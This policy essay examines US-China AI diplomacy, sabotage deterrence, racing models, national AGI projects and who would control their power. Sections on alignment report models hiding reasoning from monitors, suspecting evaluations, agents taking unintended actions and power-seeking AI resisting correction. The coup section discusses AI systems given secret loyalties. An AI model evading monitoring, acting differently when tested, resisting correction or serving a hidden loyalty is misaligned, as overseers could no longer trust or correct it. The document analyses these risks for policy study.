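The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session was part of the September trade negotiations. Officials from the two countries had already met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in 2024, but that meeting did not lead to regular talks.

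Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments agreed on a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the American one calls the subject "super intelligence". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November, but it is unclear whether it happened.

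The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. Joe Biden and Xi reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024, and the new one would extend it to conventional war. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions only Xi's general call for coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

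None of this limits the development of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI on the same day in Shenzhen. His administration had tightened the chip restrictions three days earlier. Bessent saw no conflict because, in his view, keeping a human involved in major operations has nothing to do with competition.

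The incident channel is probably the most useful result. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network by mistake, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. The military understanding is mild evidence against *Promethean Rivalry*, which had rated cooperation in that area unlikely. But an unwritten promise that nobody can check is about the easiest kind of cooperation to agree to. Stokes wants American diplomats to put AGI itself on the agenda.

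The talks also depend on a relationship that could worsen over other issues. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a kind of restraint that needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The reasoning has four steps:

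1. A state that had superintelligence to itself could dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of one could endanger them all.
2. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop such a project before it succeeds, whichever outcome they fear more.
3. They have many ways to do it. Spies can tamper with a training run, hackers can shut down a data centre or its power supply, and missiles can destroy both.
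4. A government that expects its project to be sabotaged has little to gain from starting it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position. They want to make it more stable by having governments clarify how they would respond to different provocations, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for AGI because China would notice and respond.

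Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI Advantage* (2025), are sceptical of comparing the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project with nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, which rewarded patience. A saboteur has to act before the rival finishes, guessing what it is building and how close it is, so the threat of sabotage rewards acting early.

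In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether a government could see a rival's progress clearly enough to know when to act, and whether sabotage would reliably stop that progress. An attack that only causes a delay may not deter a country with a long lead. If each successful attack sets it back six months, a country two years ahead would still be ahead after three.

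In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tries to repair the idea. Deterrence needs a line that both sides understand, a way to see when someone crosses it, and a threat the other side believes. The start of an intelligence explosion is a bad place for the line, because outsiders might not notice it until it was too late to intervene. An earlier line, based on something visible such as the size of a computing project, would leave more time. But governments would then have to agree on the line and monitor it, which is most of what a treaty would require.

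Sabotage also deters only if the target stays vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences partly for this reason. The equivalent for AI would be to leave laboratories open to foreign attack, which no government is likely to accept, since criminals and terrorists could use the same weaknesses. Security improvements that protect model weights from thieves also make sabotage a little less reliable as a deterrent.

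I would not call the idea useless, since the prospect of interference probably does make an open bid for dominance less attractive.

### Would anyone attack first?

If deterrence failed, the threatened government would have to choose between attacking and accepting its rival's lead. Stokes divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. The temptation to attack should be greatest in the second phase, when the rival seems close to AGI but can't yet use it for defence. The phases may blur together, so a government might think it was in the second when it was still in the first.

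In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller emphasises that leaders act on their beliefs about whether AGI could disarm them, even if those beliefs are wrong. He writes that a country can prevent an attack by protecting its facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threatening to retaliate, or offering rewards and reassurance that make peace more attractive. Retaliation is hard to threaten convincingly if the attack is secret, because the victim may not know who corrupted its training run or killed its lead scientist.

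These methods can conflict, because hiding a data centre to protect it will alarm a rival, while opening it to inspectors to reassure that rival gives an attacker more information about the site.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would attack the other, and cite in support a 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. Past cases give some support to this view. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, but decided against it, even though China didn't yet have the hundreds of nuclear weapons it has now. The best-known preventive strikes, such as Israel's destruction of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, were against countries that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons.

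China could also act outside the United States. Triolo suggests that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, where they get their most advanced chips. A blockade would seriously damage the industry, but it wouldn't disable the chips already in American data centres. It would therefore be a poor way to stop a project months from success, though frightened leaders might try it anyway.

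CNAS advises the United States to hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. This is sensible preparation, and officials might well learn that none of the options work. But it also creates a small security dilemma, because if Beijing heard about the exercise, it would have a new reason to hide its laboratories, which would make its intentions harder to judge.

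### One project for everyone

In 2023, the researchers Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed ending the race by making a Multinational AGI Consortium the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and ban all other work on advanced AI. Companies could still make narrower systems.

With a shared laboratory, nobody would have to cut corners to stay ahead. Researchers could stop to investigate a dangerous result without letting a rival win, and China wouldn't need to fear an American monopoly. The laboratory would also reassure governments in a way that a ban can't, because each would have its own people working there.

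A joint laboratory doesn't avoid the problem of verification, because the ban on other projects would still need inspectors. It may even make the problem worse, because scientists who worked there would learn how to build AGI, and a country that left could use their knowledge to start its own project. The members would also have to decide who would give the system its orders and what would happen if Washington and Beijing disagreed.

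The nearest precedent failed over similar questions. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and give up its own bombs once controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and refused to give up its veto over punishments for cheating. With AGI, the United States would again have the lead, and China, like the Soviet Union in 1946, would have to trust it during the transition.

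Rivals do collaborate on large scientific projects. China, Russia, the United States, the EU, India, Japan and South Korea have been building the ITER fusion reactor together since signing an agreement in 2006. Research is now planned to start in 2034, many years late. ITER's members can tolerate the delay because none of them expects a private company to finish first. A shared AGI laboratory that moved at the same pace could delay AGI, as some people want, but only if its members held back their own companies for decades.

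A smaller joint project on safety would be easier. American and Chinese researchers could develop tests for dangerous behaviour, or devices that confirm what a chip is being used for, without sharing their best models. This would produce some of the tools a later agreement would need, though it wouldn't end the competition.

### What would settle it

The clearest sign that China had started racing would be a decision to put speed ahead of self-sufficiency. Beijing might tell its companies to buy every foreign chip they could, and shift computing power from ordinary customers to one or two laboratories. A budget that named AGI as a goal, in language that couldn't also mean general-purpose AI, would be strong evidence too. A decision by Chinese developers to stop giving away their best models would be weaker evidence, because they might just want to charge for them.

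The order of events would help test the security dilemma argument. If China reorganised its laboratories within a year of the United States announcing a national AGI effort, the critics' prediction would look right. The case for restraint would be much weaker if China did so without any change in American policy.

The main test of the talks is whether officials use the incident channel when something embarrassing happens. A government that reports its own accident gives up a little pride and secrecy to reassure its rival, which is more than either has done so far. The two countries could also run a small trial of verification. Each could choose one large data centre, declare its purpose, and let the other's inspectors try to confirm it without seeing the models inside.

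## Whether a government push makes loss of control more likely

A government that suspects its rival is racing to build AGI tends to hurry, and hurrying could make it lose control of its own AI even if it wins the race.

The risk of losing control of a model starts with how it is trained. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for doing what they want, but Rendall and colleagues explain that developers mostly can't tell why the model does it. Many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training, and a model with the wrong goal might act very differently once people used it. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no off switch, so a capable enough model might resist correction even without hostility towards people. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least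 a 50% chance of emerging by 2043.

A government push could make loss of control more likely by speeding up development, or less likely if the state used its authority to impose precautions that competing companies won't take.

### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

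For example, a team with skill 0.9 and safety 0.8 scores 0.1 and loses to a team with skill 0.6 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.2. The less skilled team wins, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

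Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win by setting its own safety just below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*. If the leader chose a higher level of safety, the runner-up would do better by undercutting it, so the leader chooses *Δ*/*e*, or full safety if *Δ* is at least as large as *e*. The most skilled team therefore always wins, but it takes large risks when its lead is small relative to *e*.

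The table applies the paper's formulas with *μ* set to 1, so that dropping every precaution helps as much as the largest possible advantage in skill.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
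| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The pattern in these percentages is informative, though they aren't forecasts. Enmity between teams always raises the risk, and extra teams usually do. Extra teams can lower it if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own. A team that knows it is weak, or only narrowly ahead, knows it would gain by cutting corners.

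In the model, whether a national project lowers the risk depends on how much it raises enmity. Merging five laboratories into two national efforts cuts the risk from 67% to 42% if everyone knows everyone's skill and enmity stays at 0.5. But if turning a commercial contest into a national one doubles enmity to 1, the risk returns to 67%. Officials might be even more hostile. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", an attitude that would put enmity above 1, outside the range the model covers.

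The model also complicates Kreps's case for openness. Letting two moderately hostile teams see each other's skill lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, but it doesn't help when enmity is at its highest, and it can raise the risk when skill matters more. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

The model leaves out an important factor, which is research into better precautions. Its teams only choose how many precautions to take, while real teams can also make precautions easier to take or more effective if they have time.

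### Keeping safety ahead of capability

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, gives a simple picture of what that time is for. Each developer has a capability frontier, meaning the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, which takes three things:

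- safety progress, which extends the range
- risk evaluation, which tracks where the frontier and the edge of the range are
- capability restraint, which holds the frontier back when it gets too close to the edge

Racing weakens restraint by definition. It also leaves less time for safety progress, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every twelve months and researchers need eight months to learn how to make each one safe, which leaves them four months to spare. If the pace doubles, a new generation arrives every six months, and researchers fall two months further behind with each one. After four generations, they are eight months behind, which is more than a full generation.

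That calculation assumes that safety research doesn't speed up too. If AI halved the time safety researchers needed, from eight months to four, they would keep up. Some safety work can probably speed up that much, such as writing tests and running experiments on small models, but watching how a model behaves over months of real use can't, and neither can passing a law. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect fierce competition to pull people and computing power away from safety.

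Kreps's argument that speed is safer applies to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls state risks, which build up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts. A nuclear crisis before AGI is one, so a shorter wait means less exposure to it. Misalignment is mostly what Bostrom calls a step risk, which comes with a particular transition. A country faces that risk whether it moves to more capable AI quickly or slowly, and it is better off making the move prepared.

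A reader of Carlsmith's next essay, *AI for AI safety*, objects in a comment that an AI's safety depends on much besides its capability. This is a fair criticism of any single line between safe and unsafe models, because the same model could be harmless in a school and dangerous in charge of a power grid. Carlsmith partly allows for this, since his notion of a model's power includes what developers let it do. A government can therefore reduce the risk by restricting how people use a model, even before researchers know how to align it.

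### Where alignment stands in late 2026

Developers can't yet guarantee that their models will do as intended, so they rely heavily on monitoring them. A common method is to have one AI review another's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on 2 December that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

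According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They also often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which makes its good behaviour in those evaluations less reassuring.

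Progress itself may make models harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better initial training improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, while reinforcement learning can increase its control over what it writes. Both are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI concludes that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent. If so, a government that sped up development would mean developers need a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring sooner. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases.

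The companies also disclosed failures this year. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, though it called the impact minimal. These incidents are far less serious than an AI that nobody can stop, but they happened at two of the best-resourced companies in the field, so a new government project couldn't count on avoiding them.

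In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If that worked on the largest models, safety research might keep up with a race.

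However, the agents had a numerical score to improve, and the models were small. Nobody has a reliable score for whether a highly capable model is hiding its aims. Choosing what to work on is also harder to automate. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two safety proposals was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for a coin toss. So far, the evidence shows that AI can speed up the parts of safety research where success is easy to measure.

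### The case that a government push would help

Sam Bowman of Anthropic wrote in *The Checklist* (2024) that the company's safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology". Supporters of racing argue that alignment researchers need powerful models. If they are right, a country that falls behind in the race also loses influence over safety.

This is a strong argument for giving safety researchers access to the best models, but a much weaker one for building the next model sooner. Researchers also need time to study each generation of models, and enough computing power to do it. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence. The company disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never kept the promise. A public programme could pay for such work directly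 and make sure the researchers got the computing power they needed.

Government protection against spies would also improve safety. A thief can run a stolen model without the owner's precautions, and an owner that expects to lose its lead to theft has less reason to go slowly.

A single project could reduce what Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome. Suppose five laboratories independently judge whether a dangerous model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%, compared with 10% if there is only one laboratory. In practice the laboratories would make some of the same mistakes, so the gain from a single project would be smaller.

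Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, agree that centralising development could extend the American lead and provide some extra time. It would also make a later halt easier, since fewer developers would have to stop. But they expect a racing government to rush and lose that extra time, and they warn that a rushed project could fail even if alignment turned out to be easy.

Most of these advantages come from state authority, which doesn't require a national AGI effort. A government can protect private laboratories from spies, require outside tests before deployment and punish companies that skip them. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a legal minimum for safety would stop domestic competitors from undercutting one another on safety. It wouldn't bind a foreign rival, which is why advocates of a national project consider a lead so important.

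### Whether a leader would spend its lead on caution

Aschenbrenner's answer to the danger is to get well ahead and then "cash in" parts of the lead to get safety right (quoted in Rendall et al.). Whether this would work depends on how large the lead is and how much of it caution would use up.

The formula *s* = *Δ*/*e* gives a rough answer if one measures skill in months. Suppose skipping every precaution would save a developer a year. If enmity toward its rival were at the maximum, the leader would need a year's lead to take every precaution, and with a four-month lead it would take only a third of them. If enmity were half as high, a six-month lead would be enough for every precaution, and a four-month lead would be enough for two-thirds of them. Halving enmity therefore improves safety as much as doubling the lead, and it doesn't require anyone to build AI faster.

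In an intelligence explosion, the leading country would lose its lead quickly because it would have to keep pausing to check what it had built. A country six months ahead that paused for a month after each doubling in capability would have no lead left after six doublings, a 64-fold increase, if its rival never paused. No one knows whether a month would be long enough. The American lead over China appears to be a matter of months, so Washington could take a few short pauses or one long one before losing it.

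The leader would also have to know when to stop. If models are becoming harder to monitor and often suspect that they are being tested, there might be no warning, or it might be too ambiguous to persuade officials who have just spent hundreds of billions of dollars.

History offers examples on both sides. In the Manhattan Project, a lead of several years didn't make the United States more cautious. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb, but the project didn't slow down. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. The United States was still at war with Japan, however, so it had other reasons to continue.

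After a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for about 20 months while engineers redesigned the Apollo capsule, and it still beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. A state in a race can therefore put safety first. But NASA stopped after an accident that was obvious, fatal and limited to one spacecraft. The first serious accident with a superintelligence might kill no one at first and go unnoticed until it was too late to contain.

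AI companies have delayed products, but so far this has not slowed the race. Anthropic held back an early version of Claude in 2022, partly to avoid speeding up competition, then released it in March 2023 after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. The same month, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause for six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4, but none of the leading laboratories did.

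The companies' attitude changed in September 2026, at least in public. Amodei called for a global slowdown so that risk prevention could keep up with capabilities, which is close to Carlsmith's idea of restraint. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026), a New York Times report, says that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the companies' new position as safety over growth, even at a cost.

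Acting on it has proved harder, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) predicted. Within days, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over whether to coordinate a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" METR's November figures also show no slowdown, but two months is too short a test because some of the models it measured were probably in development before Amodei wrote.

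The September statements weaken one argument for a government push. If the heads of the leading laboratories want to slow down but hesitate because they are competing with one another, a government could help them by enforcing a common pace, whereas a race would make it harder for them to slow down.

### How to build a project that can stop

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but asks how to make such a project safer if it happens. Drawing on interviews with experts, she proposes seven features:

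| Feature | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Get warnings from technical staff to the project's leaders quickly, and protect people who dissent |
| Pause protocols | Set risk thresholds that halt work, and let both staff and leaders call an emergency stop |
| Board oversight | Give technical experts legal power to block a new training run or wider permissions for a model |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have a team separate from the managers estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint |
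| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and prepare for threats of attack, stolen weights or an internal power grab |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check an international agreement to limit AI |
| Automated research plan | Limit what AI researchers may do without human approval, and direct them towards safety |

To continue past each checkpoint, the project would need an affirmative safety case, a structured argument that the next stage is safe enough. This would put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, whereas in a race it usually falls on those who want to stop.

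Staff would report every quarter, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and each time effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) grew by a set factor. In 2025 OpenAI used a twofold threshold, Anthropic fourfold and Google DeepMind sixfold. A project that increased its effective computing power a hundredfold would trigger six reports under OpenAI's threshold, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

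For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that US intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

A fast warning is useful only if the person who receives it acts on it. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and seven people died. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a dissent process that requires complaints to be resolved as well as recorded, which might have helped in that case. The board would be a further safeguard if its members could resist pressure from a president who had promised to win.

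The most important proposal is that the leaders keep the option of abandoning rapid AGI development if they find compelling evidence that they can't do it safely. Few officials would choose to stop if that meant letting China win, so they need an alternative, and the diplomats and verification engineers who could provide one matter as much as the ability to pause. Barnett and Scher suggest that if a project's leaders judged their strategy too dangerous, they could switch to building the technology to enforce an international halt.

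These features would also slow the project down, so some advocates of racing would object to them. A government that accepted all seven would no longer be racing in the sense of letting speed drive its decisions. Its cautious national programme might well be safer than today's competition between companies, as long as other countries believed it was cautious.

### What would settle it

The best test of the argument about pace is whether safety work keeps up as development accelerates. Laboratories could publish how long they test each model before using it internally, and how much of their computing power goes to safety. If testing periods shrank while UK AISI continued to find that models were getting harder to monitor, the case against speeding up would be very strong. That case would be weaker if a monitoring method kept working through several generations of models.

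The August results need repeating on frontier models, and on failures that aren't defined for the automated researchers in advance. One good trial would be to hide a harmful goal in a large model and see whether automated researchers could find and remove it without knowing what it was. Success would support the claim that faster AI progress brings faster safety progress.

The most convincing evidence that a developer would give up some of its lead for safety would be a leading laboratory stopping a major training run on safety grounds while a close competitor carried on. Delaying a product is much easier, because the company can keep using the model itself. A government could show that it is willing to give up some of its own lead before starting any project, by passing a law that lets an expert board stop the work and by funding diplomats and verification engineers in the first year's budget.

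## Who would hold the power that a national project creates

A law that lets an expert board stop an AGI project works only if the people running the project obey it. Aschenbrenner worries about a dictator with a robot army, but an elected president or chief executive with the same army would have as little to fear from an uprising.

### Why rulers need people who can refuse

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, millions of workers went on strike, and he gave up within a week. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, but lawmakers got in and voted the decree down within hours. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon, partly credited soldiers and police officers who carried out orders half-heartedly.

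AI could replace many of the people whose help an illegal order needs. Suppose an order needs 100 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 87%. If AI replaced all but five of them, that chance would fall to about 10%. Real cases wouldn't follow this arithmetic, because one refusal rarely stops a coup and people tend to refuse together, but a plot would still have fewer ways to fail if it needed fewer people.

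AI could replace people in secret policing first. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and perhaps 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million. AI can already read and summarise messages, which was a large part of that work. Replacing infantry and riot police would take capable robots, which are further off.

Rulers also need people to work and pay taxes. If AI did most of the work, a general strike like the one that defeated Kapp would do much less damage, and a government could fund itself from its AI industry, as some do from oil. Political scientists disagree about how much oil money helps autocrats stay in power, so this argument is weaker than the one about soldiers and officials.

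### How a small group could take control

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, identifies three ways AI would help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. Someone who trains a model could give it a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to the successors it helped build. A few people could keep exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

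They describe several routes by which a group could use these advantages:

- It could stage a military coup with automated forces, either because the machines obey whoever is at the top or because someone has hacked them or built in a secret loyalty.
- It could use AI and robots to build an army of its own. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.
- An elected leader could dismantle the checks on their power step by step, using AI to plan strategy, watch opponents, sway voters and replace officials who object.

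A president is well placed for the first and last of these, because a president can give orders that look lawful. A company's leaders would have to hide loyalties in systems they sold to the armed forces, or build weapons factories without the government noticing.

Katzke and Futerman expect that the power a national project creates to win abroad would also be used to rule at home. They compare an AI with that power to a soldier, who should refuse illegal orders. By the same logic, the AI would have to put the constitution above its operators. They doubt that any limits would hold against so much power, in which case the best available outcome might be "enlightened despotism".

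But seizing power at home is easier than defeating a superpower, because a usurper doesn't have to find a rival's missile submarines and citizens can't threaten nuclear retaliation. AI too weak to give a country a decisive advantage abroad might still be strong enough for a coup. Doubts about decisive advantage therefore weaken the case for racing much more than they weaken the concern about a coup.

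### One project or several

The risk depends on who can give the systems orders, who can see what they do, and who can stop them:

| Arrangement | Who can give orders | Who can see | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state project | The president, the president's appointees and the project's managers | Staff with security clearance and a few members of Congress | The president; Congress, by changing the law or cutting the budget; courts, if a case reaches them |
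| Several private laboratories under state oversight | Each company's executives, within legal limits | Staff, outside evaluators, the regulator, and competitors who test released models | The regulator, a court or the company's board |
| Private laboratories with little oversight | Each company's executives | Staff, and outsiders as far as the company allows | The company's board or controlling shareholders; the government, with powers it holds for other purposes |

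The United States is close to the third arrangement but could move to the first without nationalising any company. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities needed for national defence. The government could use it to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the president could do this without the agreement of Congress or the courts.

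Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how merging Western AGI projects into one would concentrate power. With no competing laboratories, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, such as building a secret loyalty into an AI system. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind it. Since there is only one president, a single project would probably also have closer ties to the White House than any one of several would.

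Careful design could reduce the problem. Congress could limit the project to initial training and safety testing, and require it to give private companies models almost as good as its best. The companies would adapt these models and compete to sell them. Congress could also ban the project from lobbying or investing in the media. However, a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive, whereas a state project would share its models only because a policy required it to, and it might ignore that policy once it was powerful enough.

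The best guess of Forethought's researchers is that centralising AGI development would be bad overall because it would concentrate power, but they think nobody should be confident either way. They expect the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement to matter more than the number of projects. They also assume that the US government could regulate several laboratories fairly well, which it hasn't yet tried to do.

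Some supporters of a single project reply that AGI development will end up in one place anyway, so the government should design that place well. Forethought disagrees, because if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both profit. The government could also make the leader sell its competitors any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. If computing budgets keep growing fourfold a year and algorithms keep improving threefold, a tenfold gap equals about eleven months of progress. Those sales would keep competitors in business, but a coup takes much less than eleven months, so outsiders would still need to see what the best model was doing.

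### Are the companies any safer?

A president faces elections, impeachment and the courts, while the people who control an AI company may face none of these. Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 shows how few people can hold that control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Another single share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, and Amazon and Google hold shares with almost no voting rights.

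In October the trust had four members, including Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs CNAS. Outside shareholders can't outvote the trust's members and the founders, who total eleven people.

Those eleven check one another to some extent. If most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's. That share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share doesn't expire. Control is more divided than at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg alone has a majority of the votes. The arrangement also protects the board from investors who might want profit at the expense of safety. But it determines who picks the directors, and a plotter inside the company would care more about who can retrain the models or instruct them without anyone else's approval.

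Companies can also influence the rules that apply to them. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court.

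Safety advocates prefer the FRONTIER Act, which one House member from each party introduced in July, to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026) explains why in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Both bills require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves, and the laboratories could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft would require the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe.

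Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson, who called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Hashim thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

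The draft might also give the government no power to block a model built for a coup, because a model loyal to one person isn't a biological weapon, hasn't escaped its developer and may never launch a cyberattack. Neither the company nor the critics quoted above emphasized this gap.

The requirement to go to court is harder to judge. It would slow the government in an emergency, but also stop a president from switching off the models of a company that refused an improper request. Early in 2026 Anthropic wouldn't let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, though it said its terms included similar limits.

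This dispute is the best evidence so far that private laboratories can act as a check on the state. If a government project had owned the same models, no outside supplier could have refused. It also shows how much pressure a government can put on a company that refuses, and one refusal achieves little if another supplier agrees.

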